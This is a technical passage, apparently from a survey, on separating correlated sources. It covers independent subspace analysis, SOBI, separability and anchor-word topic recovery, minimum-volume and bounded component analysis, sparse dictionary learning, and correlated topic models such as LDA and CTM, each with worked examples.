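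Irreducibility is enough to make the decomposition unique, up to the order of the groups and the choice of basis inside each. Theis sketches a proof that places no restriction on group sizes, as does *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*. *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) shows that the result holds whenever the data have finite covariance. All the Gaussian sources share one subspace, which has no preferred directions.

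ISA doesn't recover genetics and disease as separate sources for either of the correlated pairs from the previous section. When s₂ = 0.5s₁ + 0.866e, the pair is reducible and its unique decomposition consists of s₁ and e, so ISA returns those two, as ICA does, and not s₂. The subjects in the 100 articles form an irreducible pair, so ISA would return only the plane they span.

A larger collection of topics may not split into independent groups at all. For example, genetics may depend on disease, disease on drug trials, and drug trials on statistics. Theis's theorem still applies, but the unique decomposition it guarantees may be a single group containing every topic.

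### Unknown group sizes

The uniqueness theorems assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, the analyst still has to decide which small dependences between components are real, and this decision determines the sizes of the groups. Even ten components can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

Theis computes a set of matrices from fourth-order statistics. In the right basis, matrix entries between independent groups are zero, so the nonzero entries form blocks along the diagonal, one for each group. But estimation error makes all entries slightly nonzero, so an exact test would return a single large block. Theis therefore sets entries below a threshold to zero. In a test with 10,000 samples and groups of sizes 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the method returned sizes 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. It had split a two-dimensional source into two one-dimensional ones, and Theis needed prior knowledge to rejoin them. The method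 was "quite sensitive" to the threshold, which merges groups if it is too low and splits them if it is too high.

Póczos and colleagues estimated the mutual information between every pair of ICA components, used these values as connection strengths in a graph, and looked for clusters. They demonstrated the method on ten groups of two to five dimensions each and on 4,800 computer-generated images of faces, where the clusters corresponded mostly to the mouth, eyebrows, facial profile and eyes. But they asked for four clusters, so the face experiment doesn't show that the method can find the number of groups by itself.

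Pairwise measurements can also miss a group completely. Let a and b be independent coin flips with values of +1 or −1, and let the third source be their product ab. Any two of these sources are independent of each other but together determine the third. The graph therefore has no connections between them, although they form an irreducible group of three. Ordinary ICA doesn't have this problem, since pairwise independence of the outputs is enough when the sources are independent. Szabó and Lőrincz still found pairwise comparisons to be an efficient approximation in practice.

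### Neighbourhoods and trees

Topographic ICA replaces separate groups with overlapping neighbourhoods. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, place the components on a line or grid and let neighbours share some of their variance:

sᵢ = σᵢzᵢ,  σᵢ = φ(Σₖ h(i, k)uₖ)

The zᵢ are independent signals with mean zero, the uₖ are independent sources of activity, and φ is a fixed function. The neighbourhood function h(i, k) is large when i and k are close. Neighbouring components share some of the uₖ, so they tend to be active at the same time. Components whose neighbourhoods don't overlap are independent. The pair of signals with a shared activity level of 1 or 3 is the simplest case.

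The exact likelihood contains an integral that they could not solve, so they maximise an approximation:

Σₜ Σⱼ G( Σᵢ h(i, j)(wᵢᵀxₜ)² ) + T log |det W|

T is the number of samples, and G plays the role of the log-density. If h makes each component its own only neighbour, the expression becomes an ICA likelihood. If h divides the components into separate blocks, the expression becomes the group likelihood, up to a constant factor. On image patches, neighbouring filters again had similar orientations and different phases, and the preferred orientation changed gradually across the grid.

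The overlapping neighbourhoods avoid hard boundaries between groups, but the researcher must still fix their shape and width in advance. The model also keeps the components uncorrelated. Hyvärinen and colleagues considered allowing linear correlation but decided that it did "not seem very useful", partly because many ICA methods already rule it out. Keeping components uncorrelated was reasonable for images, since image filters depend on each other mainly through their activity levels, but it excludes the most obvious kind of dependence between topics in text.

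Bach and Jordan (2003), in *Beyond Independent Components*, instead let the dependence form a tree, in which each component is linked directly to a few others. The tree may also fall into several disconnected parts, which then act as independent clusters. *Tree-dependent Component Analysis* (Bach and Jordan, 2013) gives the objective for a single connected tree T:

J(W, T) = I(s₁, …, sₘ) − Σ_{(u,v)∈T} I(sᵤ, sᵥ)

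As in ISA, this is the total dependence minus the dependence the model permits. For a fixed W, the best tree has the largest total mutual information across its links, and a simple greedy algorithm can find it. The method starts from an ICA solution, then alternates between finding this tree and adjusting W.

The links can include linear correlation, so this model comes closest to what topics need. But it can't determine the correlation between a leaf and its parent. A leaf affects the objective only through its distribution given its parent, so adding any multiple of the parent to the leaf doesn't change the objective. If disease is a leaf attached to genetics, "disease" and "disease minus half of genetics" fit equally well. With only two sources, the tree has a single link and J is zero for every W, so the objective provides no information about W. Bach and Jordan add a small penalty on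 correlation between linked components, which picks one answer by convention.

In simulations with 4 to 16 components, the better of their two versions had errors in W of 2.1 to 4.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, and misplaced 2% to 6.3% of the links. They computed the errors in W after making each leaf uncorrelated with its parent in both the true and the estimated solution, so the scores exclude the kind of mistake just described. The method also modelled the data's distribution well. With eight components and a true dependence structure much denser than a tree, its average log-likelihood on new data was 0.38 below that of the true model, while ICA's was 1.6 below. This supports the method more as a density model than as a way of recovering sources, because a tree can fit the data well without the right components at its nodes.

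### Correlated groups and too many sources

In ISA theory, two correlated groups count as parts of one larger group, unless a linear transformation happens to make them independent. Keeping them separate causes the same whitening error as in ICA. For example, if the groups are planes and a direction in one is correlated with a direction in the other, each recovered plane includes part of the other.

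All these methods also need at least as many measurements as source dimensions. Szabó and colleagues, Theis, and Bach and Jordan assume an invertible mixing matrix, and Póczos and colleagues assume more measurements than sources. Grouping sources doesn't relax this limit, so ISA can find at most 2,048 independent planes in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, too few for an overcomplete dictionary.

Several related datasets can help with identifiability. In *Joint Independent Subspace Analysis*, Lahat and Jutten study groups of Gaussian sources that can't be identified from a single mixture, and give conditions under which the correlations between linked datasets determine the groups. Each dataset still has more measurements than sources, so the method doesn't extend to superposition.

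## How can sources be separated without assuming independence?

ICA assumes that individual sources are independent, and ISA assumes that groups of sources are. Other methods replace independence with an assumption about how the sources change over time, what combinations of values they can take, or how many are active at once. Some of these methods recover correlated sources exactly.

### Using the order of the samples

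Second-order blind identification (SOBI) is the alternative closest to ICA. Like ICA, it whitens the data and then finds a rotation, but it uses the order of the samples instead of their non-Gaussianity to do so. Belouchrani, Abed-Meraim and colleagues (1997) introduced it in *A blind source separation technique using second-order statistics*.

Suppose one source changes slowly and has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one step earlier, while a second source has a correlation of only 0.1 with its own previous value. If the rotation is wrong by an angle θ, the covariance between one output now and the other output one step later is 0.4 sin 2θ, ignoring the sign. This is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90°, which at most reorders the sources or flips their signs. If both sources had a correlation of 0.5 with their previous values, the covariance would be zero at every angle, and this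 lag could not be used to find the rotation.

SOBI therefore combines several lags. If C_τ is the covariance matrix between the whitened data and the same data τ steps later, SOBI chooses perpendicular directions uᵢ that maximise

Σ_τ Σᵢ (uᵢᵀ C_τ uᵢ)²

Two sources can be separated if their autocorrelations differ at one or more of the lags used. Many applications use lags 1 to 12, a choice that *A review of second-order blind identification methods* (Pan, Matilainen and colleagues, 2022) calls arbitrary.

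SOBI doesn't depend on the shape of the sources' distributions. It can separate two Gaussian signals with a shared activity level, which ICA could not, if one signal changes more slowly than the other. But it still needs the sources to be uncorrelated with each other at every lag. If two sources have a correlation of 0.5, whitening introduces the same error as in ICA. When s₂ = 0.5s₁ + 0.866e, and s₁ and e have different autocorrelations, SOBI returns s₁ and e, like ICA. Pan and colleagues describe a weighted variant that aims to reduce estimation error and doesn't force the outputs to be exactly uncorrelated, but it also assumes uncorrelated sources.

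### Pure observations are corners

The remaining methods don't rely on whitening to separate the sources, so they can handle correlated sources. The simplest use the geometry of the hyperspectral images on which ICA failed.

Suppose a camera records two bands, red and near-infrared. Pure grass gives the reading (2, 8), soil (6, 6) and water (1, 1). A patch that is 60% grass, 30% soil and 10% water then gives

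0.6 (2, 8) + 0.3 (6, 6) + 0.1 (1, 1) = (3.1, 6.7)

The shares are never negative and add up to one, so every patch lies inside the triangle with corners (2, 8), (6, 6) and (1, 1). If the image has at least one pure patch of each material, the corners of the data are the three spectra. We can then solve for the shares in any other patch, since the two bands and the constant sum give three equations for three unknowns.

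The argument doesn't depend on how often materials occur together. Grass and soil could appear together in nearly every patch of the image, and the corners would not move as long as one pure patch of each remained. The requirement that each source appear alone somewhere is one form of separability.

With more bands and materials, nobody can find the corners by eye. Vertex component analysis finds them one at a time. A linear function on a triangle, or on its higher-dimensional equivalent, reaches its extremes at corners, so the patch farthest out along almost any direction is pure. According to *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (2012), the algorithm repeatedly projects the data onto a direction perpendicular to all the spectra found so far. Materials already found score zero along this direction, so the most extreme patch must contain a new material. Bioucas-Dias helped to develop the method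 after testing ICA on such images with Nascimento. Ma reports more than 2,000 citations for it in *On Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2021).

The method's weakness is that it relies on pure patches. One faulty pixel outside the triangle can be mistaken for a corner, and *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2023) notes that real images often have no pure pixel for some materials.

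### Parts with a pixel of their own

Separability can also hold the other way round, with each source having one measurement that no other source affects. Donoho and Stodden used this form in their 2003 paper *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for a matrix A and source values s that reproduce the data and contain no negative numbers. Geometrically, the columns of A span a cone that must contain all the data without leaving the region where every measurement is non-negative. If every measurement is above zero in every sample, the columns can be tilted slightly and the answer is not unique, so uniqueness requires data that reach the region's boundary.

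Donoho and Stodden proved that nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) has a unique solution for images of an object with several moving parts under two conditions. Each part in each position must have a pixel that only it lights up, and the data must include every combination of positions. They tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer whose four limbs can each be in one of four positions. A limb can't be in two positions at once, so the values for any two positions of the same limb have a correlation of −1/3. This violates ICA's assumption that sources are independent, but NMF still recovered all 16 limb positions.

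It did not recover the torso, which appears in every drawing, and traces of the torso contaminated several of the limbs. This happened because every drawing contains exactly one position of each limb, so we can delete the torso, add its pixels to all four positions of one limb, and still reproduce every drawing perfectly. A source that never varies has no variation to separate it, so it merges with whatever else is always present in some form.

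### Anchor words

*Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) applied the second form of separability to text. It assumes that each topic has an anchor word, which has a probability of at least p in that topic and zero in all others. "Soccer" might be an anchor for sports, even if most documents about sports don't contain it.

A single document is too short to give reliable word frequencies, so they average over documents and work with the matrix Q, which records how often each pair of words occurs in the same document. In expectation,

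Q = A R Aᵀ

where R holds the average product of each pair of topic shares. To keep a word from being counted with itself, they split each document in half and pair words from one half with words from the other.

Take two topics and three words. Genetics produces "genome" with probability 0.4 and "human" with 0.6. Disease produces "bacteria" with probability 0.2 and "human" with 0.8. Each topic's share averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The rows of Q, rescaled to sum to one, give the chance of each second word when the first is known:

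| First word | "genome" | "bacteria" | "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "genome" | 0.240 | 0.080 | 0.680 |
| "bacteria" | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.720 |
| "human" | 0.194 | 0.103 | 0.703 |

The third row is 3/7 of the first plus 4/7 of the second. Every word's row is a weighted average of the anchor words' rows, so the anchor words are the corners and words correspond to pixels. With three topics, the rows would lie in a triangle. The weights also give each topic's word probabilities. "Human" makes up 70% of all words, so occurrences of "human" from the genetics topic make up 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.3 of all words. Dividing by the topic's average share of 0.5 gives 0.6, the correct probability of "human" in that topic.

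The method recovers both topics here even though their shares are completely dependent, since each is one minus the other. It also returns R, which gives the correlations between topics. The guarantee extends to the correlated topic model.

Apart from missing anchors, the method breaks down when the topic shares hardly vary across documents. If the standard deviation of the shares falls from 0.22 to 0.1, the weights stay at 3/7 and 4/7, but the rows for "genome" and "bacteria" move five times closer together. The number of documents that the theorem requires grows with the inverse square of this distance, so it rises 25-fold. It can also grow as fast as 1/p⁶, so anchors half as common can require 64 times as many documents. If one topic's share is always a fixed multiple of another's, R is not invertible and the method fails no matter how many documents there are.

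### When nothing is pure

Even if an image has no pure patches, its edges may still show where the corners should be. Minimum-volume methods look for the smallest triangle that encloses the data. For any number of sources, they solve

minimise det(AᵀA) subject to x = As, s ≥ 0, Σᵢ sᵢ = 1

The determinant measures the volume that the columns of A span. As *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) states the main theorem, the solution is unique and correct if A has full column rank and the shares are "sufficiently scattered". *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) defines this, for r sources, as two requirements. The cone generated by the samples must contain

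C = {s ≥ 0 : Σᵢ sᵢ ≥ √(r − 1) ‖s‖}

and no rotated copy of the non-negative region may contain the samples too, other than one that just reorders the sources.

For three materials, we can draw the shares as an equilateral triangle with a pure material at each corner. C is then the circle inscribed in the triangle, and the samples must surround it. Suppose every patch mixes two materials in shares t and 1 − t, and all six such mixtures occur. They form a hexagon with two corners on each edge of the triangle. If t = 0.7, the hexagon surrounds the circle and the true triangle is the smallest that fits, though no patch is more than 70% pure. At t = 2/3 the hexagon is regular, and an upside-down triangle of the same size fits equally well. At t = 0.6 the upside-down triangle has only 64% of the true one's area, so the method wrongly picks it. One of its corners is 60% grass, 60% soil and −20%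 water, which merges grass and soil.

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014) proved in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* that the smallest enclosing shape is correct without pure pixels if the pixels are not too heavily mixed or too asymmetrically spread. Correlation between the sources does not by itself make this method fail, but a rule that holds in every pixel can. If every pixel has at least half as much soil as grass, a triangle whose "grass" corner is actually two-thirds grass and one-third soil encloses all the data and is a third smaller than the true one. A few pixels with less soil than that would fall outside the smaller triangle and so exclude it.

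The condition seems less demanding when there are many sources. C shrinks at a geometric rate as their number grows, so *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) suggests that real data will often satisfy the condition. In *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016) use the same geometry instead of anchor words to identify correlated topics from the matrix Q. Their condition is much milder, and they report better topics than earlier methods on two collections of news articles.

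### Sources that fill a box

Bounded component analysis (BCA), which Cruces introduced and Erdogan developed further, assumes that each source has a limited range and that the joint range is the product of the separate ranges. Every combination of the sources' extreme values must therefore be possible, but it doesn't matter how often each one occurs. The sources don't have to be shares that add up to one.

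The 100 articles satisfy this because all four combinations of genetics and disease occur among them. The observations lie at 0, a₁, a₂ and a₁ + a₂, the corners of a parallelogram whose sides are the two directions we want. The correlation of 0.52 changes how many articles lie at each corner but not the shape of the parallelogram.

Erdogan (2013), in *A Class of Bounded Component Analysis Algorithms*, compares the volume of an ellipsoid fitted to the outputs with the volume of the box that bounds them. Up to a constant, the ratio is

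√det Cov(y) / Πᵢ range(yᵢ)

The sources maximise this ratio. If every source is scaled to a range of 1 and the outputs are y = Gs, the numerator is the sources' own value multiplied by |det G|, so their correlations enter only through a constant factor. The range of output i is Σⱼ |gᵢⱼ|, because the sources can all reach the necessary extremes together. This is at least the length of row i of G, and by Hadamard's inequality the product of the row lengths is at least |det G|. The ratio is therefore largest when every row has a single nonzero entry, so that each output is one source. For the 100 articles, ICA returns the pair "genetics plus disease" and "genetics minus disease", which has exactly half the score of the true subjects.

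BCA fails when a corner is missing. If no article discussed both subjects, "genetics or disease" would have the same range as "disease", and the two would score equally. Similarly, if one source is gene therapy and every article on gene therapy is also about genetics, BCA can't distinguish "genetics" from "genetics other than gene therapy". The latter resembles absorption in an SAE.

The data is also less likely to include every corner of the box as the number of sources grows. The early proofs for BCA required this, and a box with 30 dimensions has over a billion corners. *Polytopic Matrix Factorization* (Tatli and Erdogan, 2022) weakened this requirement in the same way that scattering weakened separability. The convex hull of the samples only has to contain the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the box and meet a technical condition on where the hull and ellipsoid touch. The theorem also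 covers other shapes, such as the set where Σᵢ|sᵢ| ≤ 1, which suits sparse sources, and shapes in which only some sources are sparse or non-negative. *Normative Networks for Source Separation via Local Plasticity and Dendritic Computation* (2026) still uses this framework. However, the guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the right shape.

Tatli and Erdogan's result doesn't cover superposition, because it requires at least as many measurements as sources. *Convex Analysis of Mixtures for Separating Non-negative Well-grounded Sources* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2014) uses only the edges of the cone that non-negative data form, and can sometimes find the mixing matrix even with more sources than measurements. For example, four sources can form a cone with four edges in three dimensions. A source whose direction lies inside the cone of the others has no edge, so this approach can't find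 it.

### Few sources active at once

Sparsity is the most direct way to separate more sources than there are measurements. With four sources, three measurements and at most two sources active in any sample, each sample lies in a plane spanned by two columns of A. There are six of these planes, and each column lies in three of them. We can therefore find the planes first, then get the direction of each column from the line where three planes meet.

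Sparse component analysis separates sources by assuming they are sparse instead of independent (Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki, 2005, *Sparse component analysis and blind source separation of underdetermined mixtures*). In an earlier test, *Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform* (Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki, 2004) found the six planes formed by 1,000 samples and recovered the matrix with an error of 0.040. Noise of 1% raised the error to 0.12, but replacing 80% of the samples with random outliers left it at 0.040, since outliers don't collect in any one plane.

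With m measurements, the guarantee holds if at most m − 1 sources are active at once, any m columns of A are linearly independent, and every combination of active sources occurs in enough samples. Some combinations can be far more common than others, and values within a combination can be correlated. But if the values of two sources always have the same ratio when they occur together, their samples form a line instead of a plane.

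In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a more general result. Suppose at most k of m sources are active in each sample. They assume the spark condition, which means that no two different codes with at most k active sources give the same observation. This condition can hold when the number of dimensions is only a constant times k log(m/k), far fewer than m. Under this condition, given enough samples from every set of k sources, any dictionary of m columns that reproduces the data with at most k active latents per sample is the true one, apart from order and scale.

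The proof is a counting argument that starts with k × C(m, k) samples sharing one set of active sources, where C(m, k) is the number of possible sets. A rival dictionary also has only C(m, k) sets, so at least k of these samples must share one of its sets. Those k samples determine the whole subspace, so the rival's subspace matches the true one. Repeating this for every set matches all the subspaces, and their intersections give the individual columns.

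The theorem makes no assumption about how the data were fitted, so it would apply to an SAE that met its conditions. But its bound on the number of samples is enormous when there are many sources. If the active values are random, k + 1 samples suffice for each possible set of k active sources. That comes to 9,100 samples for 16 sources with four active, and about 3 × 10³⁴ for 10,000 sources with ten active. Hillar and Sommer note that experiments succeed with less data than their bounds require.

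### Which sets of sources must occur?

Requiring every set of k sources to occur would exclude most real data, in which many combinations never happen. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that far fewer sets can be enough, and that the result holds approximately when the data are noisy. For each source, the sets that contain it must have no other source in common. The proof also requires every source to appear in the same number of sets.

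For example, 16 sources can be arranged in a 4 × 4 grid so that the only sets active together are whole rows and whole columns. Each source is the only one shared by its row and its column. These eight sets, out of 1,820 possible sets of four, are therefore enough for the data to determine the dictionary, although each set needs 5,461 samples. This works even though the sources are very strongly dependent, since most pairs never occur together and no source is ever active alone.

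Gene therapy fails this test if every set that contains it also contains genetics. We can then replace the gene therapy direction with "gene therapy plus genetics" and subtract the extra genetics from the genetics latent. The new dictionary fits the data just as well, with no more active latents. If the two sources always have equal strength when they occur together, the genetics latent falls to zero on those articles, which makes the wrong dictionary sparser than the right one. More data of the same kind would not change this.

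Recovery also depends on the size of the dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar proved that a dictionary with too few columns can't fit the data closely at the permitted sparsity. One with too many may recover only some of the sources. In the grid, a dictionary with 20 columns is certain to contain at least 12 of the 16 true directions, so each surplus column can mean one fewer source recovered. The guarantee weakens quickly when sources appear in more sets. If each appears in 100 sets, a dictionary about 1% too large falls outside the theorem. This is a limit on what they could prove, and larger dictionaries may still work in practice.

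These results also concern the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Hillar and Sommer did not resolve when dictionary learning converges to the right answer, since the usual training objectives have many local optima.

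## How did topic models handle topics that occur together?

The anchor-word method recovers correlated topics, but only if every topic has a word that appears in no other topic. Most topic models don't assume this. They specify a probability distribution, called the prior, for a document's topic shares, and fitting them means finding the topics that make the observed words most probable. The standard model's prior cannot represent two topics that tend to occur together. Later models replaced this prior and predicted words better as a result, but it is harder to tell whether their topics were also better.

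### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The standard model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. It describes how a document with K possible topics could arise:

1. Draw the document's topic shares θ = (θ₁, …, θ_K) from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₁, …, α_K.
2. For each word, draw a topic according to the shares, then draw the word from that topic's distribution over the vocabulary.

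The researcher chooses K in advance. Fitting the model means working backwards from the words to the topics and the shares.

A Dirichlet distribution covers all sets of non-negative shares that add up to one, with a density proportional to θ₁^(α₁−1) × … × θ_K^(α_K−1). Its main attraction is conjugacy, which means that if we knew the topic of every word, and topic i had nᵢ words, the updated distribution of the shares would also be a Dirichlet, with parameters αᵢ + nᵢ. The α values therefore act like imaginary words that we count before reading the document. For example, if α = (1, 1, 1) and a document has six words on genetics, three on disease and one on astronomy, the new parameters are (7, 4, 2) and the expected shares are 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15.

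We can draw from a Dirichlet by drawing K independent gamma variables, which are always positive, and dividing each by their sum. If the gamma values for genetics, disease and astronomy are 3, 1 and 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the value for genetics were 8, the shares would be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The shares of disease and astronomy both fall by half, so an article with more genetics doesn't tend to have more disease relative to astronomy.

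The gamma variables are independent, so any correlation between the shares comes only from the division, as Huang and Malisiewicz point out in *Correlated Topic Model Details*. If mᵢ is the average share of topic i, the correlation between topics i and j is

−√( mᵢmⱼ / ((1 − mᵢ)(1 − mⱼ)) )

This correlation is always negative, so no choice of α can make genetics and disease positively correlated. The topics' average shares determine it completely. For K equally common topics it is −1/(K − 1), the same formula as for the materials in a hyperspectral image. With a hundred topics, that is about −0.01.

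### When does the prior affect the topics?

A long document contains enough evidence to outweigh a wrong prior, so a wrong prior need not lead to wrong topics. If the document in the example had 300 words in the same proportions, the expected shares would be 0.597, 0.300 and 0.102, almost exactly the proportions of the words. LDA can therefore estimate positively correlated shares across a collection even though its prior excludes positive correlations.

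The prior matters more for whether two subjects get separate topics at all. In the earlier example of 100 articles, 20 discuss both genetics and disease and 20 discuss only one. Recording which subjects an article covers takes 1.22 nats on average if we treat the subjects as independent, and 1.09 if we use the true frequency of each combination. A single merged topic takes only 0.67 nats, because we record only whether the article covers either subject. But the merged topic predicts words less well. If it draws equally on both vocabularies, it gives a distinctively genetic word half the probability that a pure genetics topic would. In the 20 articles on only one subject, each distinctive word therefore takes 0.69 more nats to encode. Separate topics fit better overall once each article has more than about four distinctive words if we treat the subjects as independent, or about three if we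 model the correlation.

By this rough calculation, LDA shouldn't merge genetics and disease in full-length articles, because the two subjects have many distinctive words. Merging is more likely in short documents and for narrow topics with similar vocabularies. In a related argument, Li and McCallum (2006) claim in *Pachinko Allocation* that LDA tends not to form very specific topics, because it can combine any topics in a document and many combinations of such topics would make no sense. If this is right, a model that represents correlations should be able to use more topics.

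### A Gaussian in place of the Dirichlet

The correlated topic model changes only the first step of LDA. As Blei and Lafferty proposed in *Correlated Topic Models* (2005), it draws a score ηᵢ for each topic from a multivariate Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then converts the scores into shares:

θᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ)

The resulting distribution of the shares is called logistic-normal. Geologists had used it for the proportions of minerals in rock samples.

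Suppose all three means are zero and Σ is

| | Genetics | Disease | Astronomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Disease | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Astronomy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three plausible draws give these documents:

| Scores (genetics, disease, astronomy) | Genetics share | Disease share | Astronomy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, −0.5 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.3, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
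| −0.9, −1.1, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The genetics and disease topics' shares of a document rise and fall together. In 95% of documents, the larger share is at most 2.4 times the smaller. With zero covariance, the limit would be 16 times. Numerical integration gives a correlation of 0.49 between the two shares, whereas a Dirichlet distribution with the same average shares gives −0.46.

The entries of Σ describe the scores, so we can't read them as correlations between shares. In this example, the scores for genetics and astronomy have a covariance of zero, but their shares have a correlation of −0.86. Lowering the covariance between the genetics and disease scores from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the correlation between their shares from 0.49 to 0.20. Σ is also not unique, because adding the same number to every score leaves the shares unchanged. Adding 5 to every entry of Σ makes every covariance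 positive but gives the same distribution of shares. Huang and Malisiewicz remove this ambiguity by fixing the last score at zero.

### Inference without conjugacy

The cost of the Gaussian is that conjugacy no longer holds. If we knew the topic of every word in a document of N words, the updated density of the scores would be the Gaussian density times

exp(Σᵢ nᵢηᵢ) / (Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ))^N

This product is not a Gaussian or any other standard distribution, and its integral has no closed form. Gibbs sampling, a common way to fit LDA, relies on conjugacy to redraw one unknown at a time from its exact distribution given the others. Blei and Lafferty considered the alternative sampling methods too slow for archives with millions of words.

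They used variational inference instead, which replaces the true distribution of the unknowns with the closest member of a simpler family, q. Their family has an independent Gaussian for each score, with mean λᵢ and variance νᵢ², and a separate set of topic probabilities φₙ for each word. They choose these values to maximise a lower bound on the log-probability of the document's words w:

log p(w) ≥ E[log p(η)] + Σₙ E[log p(zₙ | η) + log p(wₙ | zₙ)] + H(q)

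Here zₙ is the topic of word n, the averages are over q, and H(q) is the entropy of q. The second term includes the average of log Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ), which has no closed form. They replace the logarithm with its tangent line at ζ, using log x ≤ x/ζ − 1 + log ζ. This keeps the bound valid and adds one more number, ζ, to optimise.

The best probability of topic i for a word is then proportional to exp(λᵢ) times the word's probability in topic i. The update for λ weighs the words in the document against the term Σ⁻¹(λ − μ). If genetics and disease are correlated, this term raises the estimated score for disease in a document with many genetics words. After going through all D documents, the algorithm re-estimates the topics, the mean and the covariance matrix:

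Σ̂ = (1/D) Σ_d [ diag(ν_d²) + (λ_d − μ̂)(λ_d − μ̂)ᵀ ]

The off-diagonal entries come only from how the λ values vary across documents. In a short document, the genetics and disease scores are still correlated under the true distribution, but q treats them as independent. The method therefore probably underestimates correlations when documents are short. It can also stop at a local maximum, so it lacks the guarantee of the anchor-word method.

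Researchers still use the logistic-normal prior. *Sentence-Level Topic Modeling with Lexical and Contextual Evidence* (2026) computes the means and variances with a neural network instead of optimising them for each document. But the term that keeps the model close to its prior assumes independent Gaussian scores with unit variance. A model can thus have a logistic-normal prior without learning any correlations. *An Image is Worth K Topics* (2025) does include a covariance matrix. It applies the prior to image embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a pretrained neural network, and treats each embedding as a sum of topic directions, weighted by the topic shares, plus Gaussian noise. This is x = As + ε, with the shares as the sources.

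### Thirty topics or ninety

Blei and Lafferty compared their correlated topic model with LDA on the 1,452 articles that *Science* published in 1960, with a vocabulary of 5,612 words. They fitted both models to nine-tenths of the articles, measured the probability each model assigned to the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth, using between 5 and 120 topics. The correlated topic model assigned higher probability to the held-out articles at every number of topics. It did best with about 90 topics, while LDA did best with about 30.

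This is what we would expect from Li and McCallum's argument, but the size of the difference depends on the data. On a collection of abstracts from a machine learning conference, Li and McCallum found that held-out probability peaked at 40 topics for LDA and 60 for the correlated topic model. Held-out probability measures only how well a model predicts words, so it can't show that the extra topics correspond to real subjects.

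In a second test, Blei and Lafferty used both models to predict the rest of an article from part of it. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose between. The correlations helped most when little of the article was visible. With 50 topics and only a few visible words, the correlated topic model's perplexity was almost 200 lower than LDA's, or about 10%. When the visible words were about genetics, it gave words about disease a higher probability. LDA could not use this correlation, and needed much more of an article to predict as well.

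Blei and Lafferty fitted 100 topics to 16,351 articles from 1990 to 1999 and drew a graph of the topics. Two topics have no direct link if the corresponding entry of Σ⁻¹ is zero, which means that their scores are independent once we know all the others. To find the links, they predicted each topic's estimated scores from those of all the other topics, with an L1 penalty that sets most weights to zero. They connected two topics if each helped to predict the other. Part of a similar graph in their 2005 paper shows three dense clusters, on materials science, geology and cell biology.

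One topic in that graph has "gene", "disease", "mutations", "families", "alzheimers disease" and "breast cancer" among its leading phrases. The model could have represented this material as two correlated topics, but it used one. That may be correct, since medical genetics is a subject in its own right, but we can't tell from the covariance matrix. The clearest gain from the correlated topic model is a better account of which topics occur together. The main change in the topics themselves is that the model could use more of them.

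### Super-topics

A covariance matrix describes topics only in pairs, so it can miss a dependence among three or more. For example, a collection in which a quarter of the articles cover health, insurance and drugs together can have the same means and covariances as one in which no article covers all three. The pairwise measurements in independent subspace analysis can miss such dependences too.

Pachinko allocation, which Li and McCallum named after a Japanese game in which balls fall through rows of pins, represents such groups directly. In the version they tested, a document has shares aₛ of several super-topics, and each super-topic s has its own shares bₛₖ of the ordinary topics. To generate a word, the model picks a super-topic, then a topic within it, and then a word from the topic. The overall share of topic k is

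θₖ = Σₛ aₛbₛₖ

In Li and McCallum's example of pachinko allocation, one super-topic covers cooking and health, and another covers health, insurance and drugs. A document with a large share of the first super-topic has more cooking and more health, so the two topics can be positively correlated. The document's proportions of super-topics and the proportions of topics within each super-topic both have Dirichlet priors, which keeps the model conjugate and lets Gibbs sampling work. LDA is the special case without super-topics.

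*Vectorized Bayesian Inference for Latent Dirichlet-Tree Allocation* (2026) uses a simpler structure, a tree in which each branch uses its own Dirichlet distribution to divide its share of a document among its subbranches. If biology's share is uniform between 0 and 1, and biology divides into genetics and disease with both α values equal to 10, the shares of genetics and disease have a correlation of 0.68. But each topic has only one place in the tree, so health could not be in one branch with cooking and in another with insurance.

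Li and McCallum criticise the covariance matrix because its size grows with the square of the number of topics. In their own experiments, their model reduced the number of parameters only modestly, because every super-topic had a parameter for every topic. With 50 super-topics and 100 topics, the model has 5,000 parameters, while the covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct entries. The difference is larger with 50 super-topics and 160 topics, where the model has 8,000 parameters and the covariance matrix has 12,880 distinct entries.

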